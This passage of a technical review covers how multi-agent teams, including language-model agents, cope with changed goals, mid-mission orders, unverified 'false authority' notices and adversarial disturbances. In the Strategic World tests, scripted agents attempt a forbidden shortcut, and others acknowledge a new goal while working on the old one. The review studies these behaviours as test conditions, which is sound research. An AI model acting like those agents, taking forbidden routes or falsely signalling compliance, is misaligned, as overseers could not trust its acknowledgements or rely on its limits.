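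*Multiagent Rollout Algorithms and Reinforcement Learning* (Bertsekas, 2019) had already shown that agents that share one reward can still fail in this way. In its example, two agents have a joint cost of 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and 0 if they choose differently. Both currently choose 0, and they know everything about the task except each other's next decision. Each expects the other to stay at 0 and switches to 1, so the cost doubles to 2.

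Bertsekas's remedy has agents choose their actions in turn. The first agent announces its choice, and each later agent takes the earlier choices into account. He proves that the team then never does worse than under its original policy, provided every agent knows the state and the order of turns. With ten agents and five actions each, the team compares about 50 options per step instead of nearly ten million. In Zhao and Li's task, agents that took turns and counted the team's total reward would earn the full 321.

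Of the two fixed rules Zhao and Li analyse, only synchronised switching is always safe. They call it the only such rule, but taking turns is also safe with a whole library if the team starts from the best stored joint action and each agent changes its part only when this raises the team's score.

However, teams that take turns switching can get stuck. If the two robots in the earlier example are both going North when the payoff changes, neither gains by turning South alone, so both keep going North. Under synchronised switching, they would turn South together and get a higher payoff, as long as the library contained that policy.

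### When agents can safely choose alone

According to Zhao and Li, agents can safely choose independently if two conditions hold. The agents' separate best choices must form the team's best choice, as in value factorisation, and the stored values must still be correct after recombination. They argue that their example meets the first condition because the best joint action is unique in every state. By the usual definition it doesn't, because at the first step the best choice by each agent's own values is 0, while the team does best if both choose 1. The example therefore does not isolate the effect of outdated values as cleanly as they suggest.

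Both conditions hold when each agent's actions affect only its own state and its own reward. The team's task is then a set of separate single-agent tasks. No agent gets less reward than it would under any stored policy, so the team's total can't be lower either.

Zhao and Li propose a further test for tasks where agents' actions affect one another's rewards. When each agent has two options, 0 and 1, an agent's gain from moving from 0 to 1 must not shrink when others also move to 1. Bertsekas's example fails this test because moving to 1 gains 1 if the other agent stays at 0 but loses 2 if the other agent has also moved. The test is less general than it looks because their proof covers only values that can be split into a sum over the agents.

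Outdated values do not always cause harm. In *Zero-Shot Coordination in Ad Hoc Teams with Generalized Policy Improvement*, Nigam, Parikh and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that recombined two stored policies while working with a new teammate. The pair collected red, orange and yellow objects on a grid, and the agent had to collect the colours its teammate ignored. When the stored policies covered those colours, recombination scored 7.755, compared with 6.438 for the best stored policy. In another test, the teammate ignored yellow objects, which neither stored policy had learned to collect, and recombination scored 5.641, compared with 6.238 for the best stored policy. An agent trained with the new teammate scored about 8.1 in both tests.

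Nigam and colleagues tried to limit the damage by having the agent value its policies by a difference reward instead of the team's reward. The difference reward is the team's reward minus the average reward if the agent had acted at random, so it gives less weight to objects that the old teammate would have collected. This change raised the score from 7.066 to 7.755 in the first test but lowered it from 6.206 to 5.641 in the other.

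### Collisions on a grid

Zhao and Li then varied how strongly agents affect one another. Two agents move on a five-by-five grid for 40 steps and earn reward for being near certain cells. If both head for the same cell, they collide with a set probability, and the blocked agent receives a penalty of 2. The agents' best regions are separate in one task and overlap in the other. The table shows the team's return with a library of four policies. "Composer" is a learned rule Zhao and Li propose, and "retrained" is a team trained from scratch on the new goal.

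| Task | Collision probability | Synchronised | Independent | Composer | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate regions | 0 | 23.42 | 38.73 | 38.40 | 38.69 |
| Separate regions | 1 | 23.44 | 38.31 | 38.25 | 38.48 |
| Overlapping regions | 0 | 31.52 | 38.77 | 38.44 | 37.56 |
| Overlapping regions | 0.25 | 31.36 | 29.96 | 31.52 | 30.56 |
| Overlapping regions | 0.5 | 31.27 | 21.04 | 30.94 | 31.08 |
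| Overlapping regions | 0.75 | 31.15 | 13.67 | 30.71 | 30.67 |
| Overlapping regions | 1 | 31.24 | 7.07 | 31.18 | 30.33 |

With separate regions, independent choice scored about 15 points higher than synchronised switching because no stored joint policy sent both agents to their best places. With overlapping regions, it scored higher only when collisions were rare. Linear interpolation between the first two overlapping rows gives a crossover at a collision probability of about 0.2. Each rule does badly in the settings where the other does well, but their averages over all the settings are nearly equal (28.35 for synchronised switching and 28.22 for independent choice).

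Both mistakes lowered scores more in larger teams. When five agents had overlapping regions and collisions were certain, independent choice scored −37.00, synchronised switching scored 47.29, and the composer scored 66.34.

The collision penalty is not among the features, so neither rule takes it into account, however accurate the stored successor features are. The grid therefore does not isolate the effect of outdated values. Synchronised switching avoided collisions because none of the four stored policies sent both agents to the contested area. When Zhao and Li added one that did, synchronised switching chose it and fell to 7.08, and collisions became certain, although the library still held a policy worth 31.24. Switching together protects a team from untested combinations of policies, but when the values are wrong, the whole team can switch to a bad policy at once.

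### Learning which policies to combine

The composer has two layers. The lower layer estimates successor features for each agent. It builds on *Universal Successor Features Approximators* (2018), which introduced a network that can estimate successor features for many policies and goals. Zhao and Li also give the network the teammates' goals, so its estimates reflect how teammates with those goals usually behave. Nigam's *Collaborative Decision-Making in Ad Hoc Teams* (2026) proposes a similar network that takes a description of the teammates' policy, which the agent would infer by watching them.

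The upper layer, the composer, reads the full state, the goals and every agent's estimated values, and assigns each agent a stored policy to follow. It starts by copying the choices the agents would make independently, then learns from the reward the team actually receives. The composer resembles the coordinator that Lee and colleagues proposed for fleets.

On the grid, the composer came close to the better fixed rule in every setting. Its advantage over independent choice comes partly from its training reward, which includes the collision penalty. The composer slightly outscored the retrained team in several rows, which suggests that retraining had not found the best policy. For two agents, Zhao and Li used 8,000 episodes to train the lower layer and 1,000 to train the composer, compared with 4,000 to retrain for one goal. By that count, using the composer takes fewer episodes in total than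 retraining for each goal if a team has to serve three or more goals.

Zhao and Li argue that the composer should always match or beat independent choice, because it starts from independent choice and training moves it only towards higher team value. They have no proof that learning will achieve this, and no guarantee that the composer will match the best stored policy. In a separate test with the same four policies and a collision probability of 0.5, the composer scored 28.34, almost three points below synchronised switching.

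### Traffic signals at 196 junctions

Zhao and Li's larger test simulates a Manhattan grid of 28 by 7 junctions, with one agent controlling the signals at each. Queues spill back from one junction to the next, so every agent affects its neighbours. The four features are queue length, waiting time, traffic pressure and speed. In one task, all junctions use the same weights for these features. In the other, each junction has its own weights, drawn from between 0.5 and 1.5 times the usual values.

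| Goals | Rule | Return | Completed trips | Mean wait (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Synchronised | 1,993 | 356 | 11.95 |
| Shared | Independent | 2,009 | 368 | 10.35 |
| Shared | Composer | 2,165 | 518 | 6.60 |
| Different | Synchronised | 1,527 | 352 | 8.50 |
| Different | Independent | 1,515 | 337 | 8.57 |
| Different | Composer | 1,650 | 483 | 5.48 |

The composer raised the return by about 8% over the better fixed rule in both tasks, and the number of completed trips by about 40%. With shared goals, the average completed trip took 288 seconds, compared with 275 under independent choice. Zhao and Li explain that the composer's total includes long trips that the other rules left unfinished.

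The junction experiment doesn't show which of the two fixed rules is better, since their returns differ by only about 1%. If anything, the order is the opposite of what the paper's theory suggests, because independent choice should help most when junctions have different goals. The results have no error ranges. They also include no retrained network for comparison, so only the grid experiment supports the paper's claim that the composer matches retraining.

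A smaller test of library size casts doubt on the safety guarantee in practice. With a single stored policy, the network never switches, and it earned 2,032 on the shared goal. Synchronised switching among five policies earned 1,993. If the stored values were correct, adding policies could not have lowered the return below the first policy's, so either the estimated values were inaccurate or the difference of 39 is noise. Independent choice also earned less than the single policy.

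### Which agents need to switch together

These results support joint switching when agents affect one another. In the overlapping task, independent choice failed even though every agent on the grid had the new goal, so agents may need to coordinate their responses as well as be told about a change. When agents don't interact, forcing them to switch together only reduces their options, and it lowered performance by about 15 points in the task with separate regions.

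Bertsekas suggests a compromise in which agents that strongly affect one another form groups, for example by location, and coordinate only within their group. Similarly, each junction in the traffic version of the composer uses information only from its direct neighbours.

Under synchronised switching, each agent can work out the team's choice on its own because all agents see the same state and know the same goals. Agents with different views of the state could pick different policies, and the safety proof would no longer apply. They would need to exchange messages before switching, as the helicopter pilots did when they confirmed a joint task. Zhao and Li did not test how much overhead these messages would add or what would happen if some were lost.

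### Goals outside the library

All these methods need someone to choose the features before training. A traffic network that measures queues, waiting, pressure and speed can trade them off in new ways, but no choice of weights will make it give priority to ambulances. The composer is also limited because it learns from the range of goals its designers expect. For a single agent, *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2019) extends the performance guarantees to goals that are not weighted sums of the features, but Zhao and Li offer no such result for teams.

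Some goals also depend on the order of events, such as fetching a key before opening a door. *Automata-Conditioned Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes goals as automata, which are diagrams of stages and the events that lead from one to the next. Teams trained on automata with at most five stages also met goals with up to ten. Two-agent teams did noticeably well on the larger goals that only required reaching certain places. Automata let designers express more kinds of goals, but designers still have to define the events in advance.

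Robots on long missions may be given goals that nobody specified in advance. Santos and Tumer (2026), in *Multi-Objective Adaptation After Deployment*, give the example of a remote team sent to do scientific experiments and later reassigned to logistics or maintenance. A team's Pareto set contains the stored policies that no other policy beats on one objective without doing worse on another. They argue that a team can often handle changed priorities by switching to another policy in this set. If conditions change too, a policy that used to be inferior may become the best one available.

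One of their examples also shows how hard it is to list every useful feature. After a wheel on the Mars rover Spirit failed, operators drove the rover backwards, and the locked wheel dug a trench that exposed silica deposits, a possible sign of past habitable conditions. A designer who scored policies only by distance travelled would have counted the damage purely as a loss.

Santos and Tumer propose that teams use world models, which are learned simulators, to estimate how stored policies would perform now without trying each one on real robots. A team could update its model whenever the predictions stopped matching events. They report no experiments and warn that robots adapting separately may not improve the team's performance. Zhao and Li's counterexample suggests that the same risk applies when priorities change, even if the library already contains a good policy for the new goal. A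 world model could help by simulating combinations of policies before the robots use them, but someone would still have to specify how to score performance on the new goal.

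## Orders that change in the middle of a mission

In the traffic and grid experiments, every agent knew the new goal before the episode began. An order that arrives during a mission is harder to follow because it may interrupt an action that takes many steps, and some agents may hear of it late or not at all. *Robust Instruction Compliance in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Marchesini and colleagues, 2026) studies only the interruption, using teams in which every agent hears each order immediately.

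### How an order distorts what a team learns

The agents choose macro-actions, such as carrying a tomato to a cutting board, that each run for several steps. When a new order arrives, every agent stops its current macro-action and chooses again. Each order has its own reward function. For example, the reward function for "Don't use the left cutting board" penalises using that board. When no order is in force, the team earns the ordinary task reward.

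The agents learn by estimating values, meaning the discounted reward still to come. A Bellman update corrects the estimate for the current state by moving it towards a target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state:

target = r + γV(s′, c′)

Here s′ is the next state and c′ is the order in force there. If a new order has just arrived, V(s′, c′) depends on the new order's reward function, while r came from the old one. If an order arrives with probability β, the value of a state without orders becomes

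V(s, none) = E[r + γ(βV(s′, order) + (1 − β)V(s′, none))]

Lin and colleagues call this mixing "cross-contamination". It can make agents ignore orders, or change their ordinary behaviour because an order might come.

The following numbers are illustrative. A robot with no order in force can walk to the left or the right cutting board. Walking earns nothing, and γ is 0.9. There is a 20% chance that the order against the left board arrives during the walk. Being at the left board is worth −10 if that order arrives and 20 if no order does. Being at the right board is worth 16 in either case.

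| Update | Choice | Target if no order arrives | Target if the order arrives | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Left | 18 | −9 | 12.6 |
| Standard | Right | 14.4 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Corrected | Left | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Corrected | Right | 14.4 | 14.4 | 14.4 |

With the standard update, the robot learns to avoid the left board even when nobody has forbidden it.

The correction, called MAVIC (Macro-Action Value Correction for Instruction Compliance), applies only when the order changes. It adds γ[V(s′, c) − V(s′, c′)] to the reward, where c is the old order and c′ is the new one. The new order's value cancels out, and the target becomes r + γV(s′, c), as if the old order had stayed in force. At the left board the correction is 0.9 × (20 + 10) = 27, which raises the target from −9 to 18. For a macro-action that lasts τ steps, γ^τ replaces γ. The paper's formula for the return can be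 read as adding the correction to a reward that already includes it, but it should be added only once.

Lin and colleagues prove that, if the values are exact, a policy that is optimal under the corrected reward is also optimal for each order taken separately. The correction is applied only during training. Afterwards, the agents receive the order, encoded as numbers by a fixed language model, and choose a macro-action.

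Anticipating orders is sometimes useful. If the order arrives 20% of the time, the robot in the example earns more on average by going to the right board. MAVIC gives up that advantage so that possible orders do not distort ordinary work. A team trained this way has no reason to hold anything in reserve, even for an order that is likely to come.

### Following orders without forgetting the task

The tests used three simulated tasks. In Box Pushing, two robots push a large box together and may be ordered to leave it. In Warehouse, three robots bring tools to human workers, who may ask for a different tool. In Overcooked, three agents prepare dishes alongside a human who may forbid the use of a cutting board, ask for an ingredient or direct a single move.

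Lin and colleagues compared MAVIC with two other training methods. "Naive" teams faced the same interruptions but used the standard update. "Switch" teams kept one order, or none, throughout each training episode. The table gives each team's score on the ordinary task without orders, then the share of orders it followed when orders arrived at random. Each figure is an average over five training runs.

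| Training | Overcooked | Box Pushing | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAVIC | 122.3 / 99% | 288.3 / 99% | 438.9 / 93% |
| Naive | 3.6 / 93% | 270.6 / 5% | 359.1 / 92% |
| Switch | 104.0 / 99% | 267.9 / 6% | 454.5 / 86% |
| Never trained on orders | 152.3 / – | 290.4 / – | 473.7 / – |

The naive Overcooked agents avoided tomatoes and the left cutting board even when no order was in force. They needed both for cooking, so they hardly ever completed the ordinary task. In Box Pushing, the naive team instead ignored nearly every order, because obeying meant giving up the reward of 300 for the large box.

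Cross-contamination cannot be the whole explanation, because the switch team followed only 6% of orders in Box Pushing even though it never changed orders within a training episode and so its values could not mix. Lin and colleagues blame unstable training and poor exploration. A team that starts an episode under the order "don't move", and obeys it, never learns what to do under that order anywhere else. The comparison with the naive team is therefore the better test of the correction, since both teams trained with interruptions.

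MAVIC still trades some performance for obedience, although Lin and colleagues say it eliminates that trade-off. In Overcooked, it scored 20% below the team that never trained on orders. The gap was 7% in Warehouse and under 1% in Box Pushing.

Another test in Warehouse shows why the old order's value has to go back into the target. One variant removed the new order's value without replacing it, as though the mission ended whenever an order arrived. It did about as well as MAVIC on the ordinary task (420.1 versus 423.4), but under interruptions it completed 4.4% of episodes, versus 96.9% for MAVIC.

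The trained teams followed three unfamiliar phrasings of known orders at least 99% of the time. They nearly always responded to impossible orders, such as "fly", with the same macro-action, so an operator could not tell from the response that the team had not understood. Designers also have to list the macro-actions in advance.

### From a new order to different work

In many real teams, one member hears the new order and has to tell the rest. At Emory University, Kim, Agichtein and colleagues (2026), in *When the Plan Changes*, built a test of this situation in a simulator called Strategic World. (They are not the group that developed LEICA.)

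Three agents are repairing a fictional water network when the goal changes to delivering bottled water. Each agent owns a repair job of eight units of work, a delivery job of two, and another obligation, usually of one unit, that applies whatever the goal. One shortcut is always forbidden. A mission lasts 18 time steps, and each agent gets one action per step. It can do a unit of work, acknowledge a notice, adopt the new goal, send a notice to one teammate, or take over a task whose owner has left.

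The simulator records five events separately:

1. The official goal changes.
2. A notice of the change reaches an agent.
3. The agent acknowledges the notice.
4. The agent adopts the new goal as its own plan.
5. The agent does work that serves the new goal.

None of these events automatically leads to the next. An agent may reply "understood" and keep repairing pipes, and from outside it looks the same as a teammate that has received no notice. Kim and colleagues therefore check whether an agent had received a genuine notice before each piece of work on the old goal. If it had not, they call the work "uninformed", and better communication might have prevented it. Otherwise, the agent had the information but failed to act on it.

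They also count every agent that could have responded, including those that never received the notice. Otherwise, a team would seem to adapt quickly even if one agent adapted at once and two never did.

### Six disturbances and five scripted teams

The tests cover six kinds of intervention:

- **Replacement:** the goal changes from repair to delivery, and only one agent receives the notice.
- **Retained constraint:** the goal changes while older obligations are unfinished, and the ban on the shortcut stays.
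- **Condition:** the regular route closes, but the goal stays the same.
- **False authority:** a notice claims to come from a human but has no verification, and the real goal stays the same.
- **Membership:** one agent joins and another leaves during a change of goal, and the tasks of the one that left remain assigned to it.
- **Partition:** one agent loses contact during the change and reconnects later.

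Each of the six kinds of disturbance has six timings, which makes 36 cases. Messages take one, two or three steps to arrive, and the disturbance starts slightly earlier or later. Kim and colleagues ran the cases with scripted agents, most of which had a deliberate fault.

| Script | What the agents do | Missions completed |
|---|---|---|
| Structured | Acknowledge and adopt verified orders, tell teammates, then work | 24/36 |
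| Trust-all | The same, but they also accept unverified orders | 18/36 |
| Acknowledge-only | Acknowledge, but neither adopt the goal nor tell teammates | 12/36 |
| No-relay | Adopt the goal, but do not tell teammates | 12/36 |
| Unsafe | Attempt the forbidden shortcut | 0/36 |

The acknowledge-only and no-relay teams succeeded in exactly the 12 cases where the goal stayed the same. Whenever it changed, they failed.

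The structured team had no deliberate fault but still failed 12 times, mostly because it ran out of time. Its agents spent turns acknowledging, adopting and relaying the change before they did any work, and they sent some messages to teammates that already had the news. With a deadline of 36 steps instead of 18, the team completed 34 missions and failed two. Both failures were in the membership cases, where the only informed agent could leave before telling the others.

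A more efficient script changed the order of these actions. The first agent to hear of a change tells all its teammates before acknowledging or adopting it, and they normally don't relay it again. The team using this script completed 35 of 36 missions within 18 steps and all 36 within 36 steps. When Kim and colleagues disabled either adopting or relaying, it completed only 12, even with the longer deadline.

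The efficient agents skip the round of confirmations that the helicopter pilots used to establish a joint intention. They can do this safely because the simulator never loses a message it has accepted. With unreliable radios, the harm from skipping confirmations might outweigh the benefit of the turns saved.

### Three failures with the same score

Many tests report only whether the mission succeeded, how many tasks the team finished and how many agents acknowledged the order. Kim and colleagues constructed three runs to show what these measures can miss. In all three, agent A receives the new goal at step 4 and acknowledges it at step 5. The runs differ only at step 6, after which every agent waits.

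| Event at step 6 | Mission succeeded | Required tasks finished | Agents that acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, which knows the new goal, works on the old one | No | 0 | 1 |
| B, which has heard nothing, works on the old goal | No | 0 | 1 |
| An agent tries the forbidden shortcut, and the simulator blocks it | No | 0 | 1 |

Each run needs a different fix. A has to act on what it knows, B needs the message, and in the last run the agent has to stop choosing a forbidden route. These runs show that the summary can hide the cause, but they don't measure how often this happens in practice.

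The scripted teams show the same problem on a larger scale. The acknowledge-only and no-relay teams both completed 12 missions, but the acknowledge-only agents worked on the old goal 89 times after receiving the new one. In the no-relay team, agents that had never been notified of the change did 375 pieces of work. The unsafe agents tried the shortcut 1,533 times, but the simulator blocked every attempt, so a count of actual violations would have been zero.

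### Telling teammates before working

Kim and colleagues then replaced the scripts with a small language model, a version of Qwen3 with four billion parameters. It failed all nine missions, including the three in which nothing changed. It finished 15 of the 18 required tasks in the unchanged missions and 9 of 18 when the goal was replaced. The three runs in each condition were identical, so the nine missions amount to only three separate observations.

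Only one of the three agents received the new goal, and none adopted it. Since the model could not complete even the unchanged mission, its failures under a new goal are not evidence of a particular weakness in coordination. The model acknowledged, adopted or forwarded a notice every time it was told to do just one of these, but when it had to do all three in order, it acknowledged the notice three times.

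The researchers added a filter to get a usable starting point. It hid finished tasks, other agents' tasks and forbidden routes, and it stopped an agent from working while it had a verified order that it had not adopted. With the filter, teams of three model agents completed an unchanged repair mission and an unchanged delivery mission. But in a trial with a new goal, the model began its own deliveries before it had told both teammates.

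The remedy was a guard that blocked an agent's own work until the agent had sent the notice to everyone. The model still had to choose the actions that sent it. Kim and colleagues fixed four new test settings in advance and ran each with four kinds of support. Every team had one model agent and two scripted teammates.

| Support | Missions completed | Required work done | Notices received |
|---|---|---|---|
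| Filter only | 1/4 | 33/39 | 9/12 |
| Filter and a general reminder to coordinate | 0/4 | 31/39 | 11/12 |
| Filter and advice about routes | 0/4 | 33/39 | 11/12 |
| Filter and guard | 4/4 | 39/39 | 12/12 |

Reminding the model to coordinate got more notices through, but the model completed no missions. Timing mattered as well as coverage, and the time of the first notice can be a misleading measure of it. In one setting, the agent with only the filter sent its first notice at step 8, one step before the guarded agent. But the filter-only agent's second teammate received nothing before the deadline, while both of the guarded agent's teammates received theirs in time.

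The guard test covers only four settings and one small model, and the scripted teammates reliably responded correctly once they had the notice. The filter had already forced the model to adopt each order before working, so the test examines spreading the news rather than whether the model obeys. It supports the practical design rule of telling everyone before starting work, but it does not estimate how a team made entirely of language models would behave.

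### Current models when a request changes

Tests of stronger models under changing goals have often used a single agent. *DynaRev* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave web-browsing agents 181 tasks in which the user changed the request partway through. For example, the user might see the results of a flight search and then ask for nonstop flights only. A judge model assessed each agent's behaviour just after a change, separately from the final result.

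| Model | Suitable immediate response | Task fully completed | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 66.8% | 43.1% | 43.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 69.4% | 42.5% | 33.1 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 68.4% | 39.2% | 50.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 68.3% | 36.5% | 43.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 68.8% | 28.2% | 24.9 |

The models reacted to changes about equally well, so their immediate reactions explain little of the difference in final results. Some of the difference may come from agents that stopped too early to receive a change, since the user sends it only when the agent reaches a certain stage. These agents still lose the marks for it. GPT-6.1 Sol took far fewer steps than the others, which would fit this explanation. The ranking at the top is also uncertain, because DeepSeek's model was both a contestant and the judge.

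Even an agent that has received every message may not keep track of which requests still apply. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) turned coding, mathematics and other tasks into conversations in which the user replaced some requirements and withdrew others. Eight models fully solved 58% to 64% of the tasks when given the final request directly, but 18% to 26% in the hardest conversations. Length alone does not explain the drop. In a separate comparison, direct requests scored 0.778, conversations without changes scored 0.734, and conversations with changes but the same number of turns scored 0.469.

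The same study tested the effect of keeping an explicit list of the requirements still in force. On conversations of medium difficulty, a list maintained by the model raised the average score from 0.367 to 0.467, and a perfectly accurate list raised it to 0.549. That was still far below the score for a direct request, so losing track of the request was only part of the problem. The old requests were still in the conversation, which may also have lowered the scores.

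*LiveGeo* (2026) measures separately how well models identify events in a changing geographic world and how well they replan in response. In one setting, Gemini 3.7 Flash identified events correctly in 32.9% of cases but replanned correctly in only 17.4%. GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3.8-Max showed the opposite pattern, replanning better than they identified events. A single adaptation score would have hidden this difference.

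### Language-model teams

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) found, with teams of 13 models, that skill at a task does not guarantee the ability to work together. To locate a team's failures, testers need to know what each agent knew when it acted.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested teams of agents in a simulated clinic. Between 17 and 52 agents each acted for one caller, and urgent patients needed appointments in a full calendar. The goals did not change, but in half of the scenarios the facts that made a case urgent arrived over several calls. When a team of Claude Opus 5 agents missed such a patient, the agent responsible had all the facts by its last action in 57% of cases. Lack of information was a larger problem for Claude Sonnet 5, since at least one agent held all the facts at some point in only 47% of the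 missed cases.

Simple instructions helped both models. Paliskara and colleagues told the agents to book urgent patients for the same day, to act on information from other callers and to finish the booking before ending the call. Across all the scenarios, success rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5. More messaging did not necessarily help, since Opus 5 teams with shared patient notes did 11.5 points better without direct messages than with them.

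*Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) uses a related measure for cases where a teammate changes its plan. The "belief–action gap" is the share of decisions in which an agent correctly infers what its partner is doing but chooses an action that does not fit.

These measures rely on visible behaviour, whereas Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues (2026), in *Drift No More*, examined activity inside the model. In conversations between ten agents running on a small Qwen model, they compared each agent's internal activity with the patterns that represented its task, its role and the team's latest shared information. Similarity to all three fell together, from about 0.80 to about 0.43, in turns that a judge model considered off course. Their stress tests also included a sudden task switch. The method requires access to a model's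 internals, which companies that sell models as a service do not usually give.

*DynaHMRC* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) changed the goal of whole language-model teams. Robots with different abilities, including fixed arms and drones, packed objects, sorted coloured shapes or made sandwiches in a simulated home. At step 5 the list of required objects changed. The robots elected a leader at the start, and the leader updated the division of work after regular group discussions.

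When the goal changed during a mission, teams running on GPT-4o completed 83.5% of missions, while teams running on a small Qwen model that the researchers had trained for these tasks completed 80.5%. The Qwen teams did clearly better than the GPT-4o teams after every other kind of change, such as the loss of a robot (79.2% versus 59.6%). Yu and colleagues suggest that efficient teams commit early to the original goal and then have more to undo. For example, if the bottom ingredient of a sandwich changes, the robots must first remove everything on top of it.

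The detailed results fit that explanation. The specialised teams fell behind mainly in sandwich-making, where teams with two types of robot succeeded in 61% of runs, compared with 96% for GPT-4o. In packing, where a new item does not disturb the others, the specialised teams did as well as GPT-4o or better. This is some evidence that efficiency itself can make a team brittle, at least when work is hard to reverse. However, the specialised model may also have been trained on too few changed goals. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the success rates do not show what current models can do.

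The leader mattered more when the goal changed. Removing it lowered the specialised teams' success rate by 20 percentage points in those missions, compared with 13 points in unchanged ones. But giving all the planning to one model worked badly. With three types of robot and a changed goal, a central planner that issued every action completed 36% of missions, compared with 69% for the specialised teams and 74% for teams using GPT-4o. In one failure, the planner misjudged the team's progress, and every robot stood idle while an object was still missing.

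## Teams under sensor noise, action errors and failing teammates

A team can have the right orders and still fail because a sensor drifts, a motor misses a command or a member breaks down. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained teams in undisturbed simulations and then tested them under 13 kinds of disturbance. (They are not the group behind *StarCraft+*.)

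The 18 tasks come from four simulators. In six tasks, a pair of robot hands catches, stacks or turns objects. In another six, quadrotors (small drones with four rotors) fly to target positions. In three, agents control traffic. In the last three, agents keep the voltage steady in power networks with 6 to 38 solar installations, with one agent running each installation. The teams learned with MAPPO; HAPPO, a related method suited to agents with different roles; or MADDPG, in which agents explore by adding random noise to their actions.

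Li and colleagues count 82,620 experiments by multiplying five training runs by 18 tasks, 34 variants of the training settings and 27 tests. By that count, they trained 3,060 teams. One test has no disturbance, 13 measure performance during a disturbance, and 13 measure it afterwards.

### Scores during and after a disturbance

The study scores a joint policy π in two ways:

robustness(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | ordinary start, disturbance u throughout]

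resilience(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | start at sᵤ, no further disturbance]

Both averages are over the possible disturbances u, and sᵤ is a state the team ends up in because of u. To test resilience, the researchers disturb a team, stop the disturbance and start a new episode from the state the team has reached.

A team can be resilient without being robust. In the first quadrotor task, two quadrotors fly to separate goals. While small errors distorted their sensor readings, they reached the right areas but kept drifting off their exact targets. Once the errors stopped, they flew to the goals without trouble, so this team was resilient but not robust.

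In the other task, two quadrotors share a goal among obstacles. They still reached it when the obstacles were larger and more numerous, with only minor collisions. The recovery test removed the extra obstacles but started the quadrotors close to the goal. One accelerated too hard, overshot and had to turn back, and both then struggled to hold their position. Earlier flights had started farther from the goal, and the policy failed to distinguish the new situation from similar ones in its training. This team was therefore robust but not resilient. (The paper's appendix swaps the headings of the two cases.)

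The resilience formula measures the return after the disturbance, but not how much of the lost performance the team regains. Each team also seems to start from the state its own disturbed run reached, so a team that copes well with the disturbance gets an easier start. Starting every team from the same set of damaged states would better separate the ability to recover from the ability to cope with the disturbance.

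### How each disturbance reaches the team

Six of the 13 disturbances affect what agents observe, and six affect what they do. In both groups, the disturbance takes one of three forms:

- **Random:** noise in the observations, or random actions.
- **Greedy:** at each step, the small sensor error that most changes the agent's behaviour, or an action that looks as bad as possible.
- **Learned:** errors or actions chosen by an attacker that has trained to do the most harm over a whole episode.

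Li and colleagues applied each form either to all agents with strength ε = 0.1 or to a single agent with ε = 0.2. For actions, the disturbed policy is

ε · (harmful policy) + (1 − ε) · (trained policy)

At ε = 0.1, an agent therefore takes a harmful action on about one step in ten. How much this matters depends on the size of the team. If errors strike independently, at least one of two quadrotors acts wrongly on 19% of steps. In a power network with 38 agents, at least one does so on 98% of steps. When only one agent is faulty, the figure is 20% for any team size. (An appendix instead describes the learned attack on a single agent as controlling it at every step, which would be much harsher.)

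The last disturbance changes settings of the environment, such as mass, maximum speed or electricity demand. The researchers drew 50 combinations of settings and recorded the worst result. Some settings, such as the penalty for a collision, are part of the reward, so changing them alters the score of a team with fixed policies but not its behaviour.

### Better cooperation helps most when the disturbance is mild

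Teams that scored higher without a disturbance usually scored higher with one too. When the surroundings changed, the correlation was above 0.88 for robustness and above 0.95 for resilience, though the altered rewards make those figures harder to interpret. The link weakened steadily as disturbances took away more of the teams' performance. Li and colleagues report correlations of 0.85 and 0.76 between the severity of the disturbance and the weakening of the link.

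This counts against the idea that optimising a team always makes it brittle. A team that performs better can tolerate small errors even if nobody trained it to. But part of the link between ordinary performance and tolerance of errors probably comes from teams that had learned little and scored badly everywhere. Under severe disturbances, ordinary performance was a poor predictor of how well a team coped, and robustness and resilience were only weakly related.

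Teams trained with the MADDPG algorithm coped better with wrong actions, while those trained with MAPPO or HAPPO coped better with wrong observations. MADDPG agents add noise to their own actions throughout training, which explains the first result because they have practised with action errors. Li and colleagues attribute the second result to the central value estimate that MAPPO and HAPPO use in training, but this explanation is incomplete because MADDPG uses one as well.

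### Robust to one disturbance, not to another

Testing a team under only one disturbance saves time, but the result may not hold for others. Li and colleagues compared all pairs of disturbances. Teams that did well under one kind of sensor error tended to do well under other sensor errors, but this was a much weaker predictor of how they would handle wrong actions or changed surroundings. Similarly, how well a team coped with small errors in every agent only weakly predicted how well it would cope with a large error in one.

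The paper calls these disturbances "uncorrelated", but its tests show only that correlations between different kinds of disturbance are lower than those within a kind, not that they are zero. Even so, a test with noisy cameras does not replace one with a faulty motor, and neither replaces one in which a team member malfunctions badly.

Earlier robust methods protect teams against some errors but not others. Li and colleagues mention EIR-MAPPO, which trains teams to withstand wrong actions but leaves them vulnerable to wrong observations. M3DDPG prepares teams for small errors by all their agents, but they fail when one agent makes large errors.

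### Training settings that help or hurt

Researchers usually tune a learning algorithm's settings to get the best score when there are no disturbances. Li and colleagues varied 15 such settings one at a time across 18 tasks. In 9 of the tasks, changing one setting affected the results more than switching to another algorithm.

One setting is which version of the team to keep. Most software keeps the version from the end of training. Li and colleagues instead tested the team at intervals and kept the version with the highest sum of cooperation, robustness and resilience, a method they call early stopping. On average, this raised cooperation by 2.85%, robustness by 13.62% and resilience by 2.48%. Robustness and resilience kept changing after cooperation levelled off.

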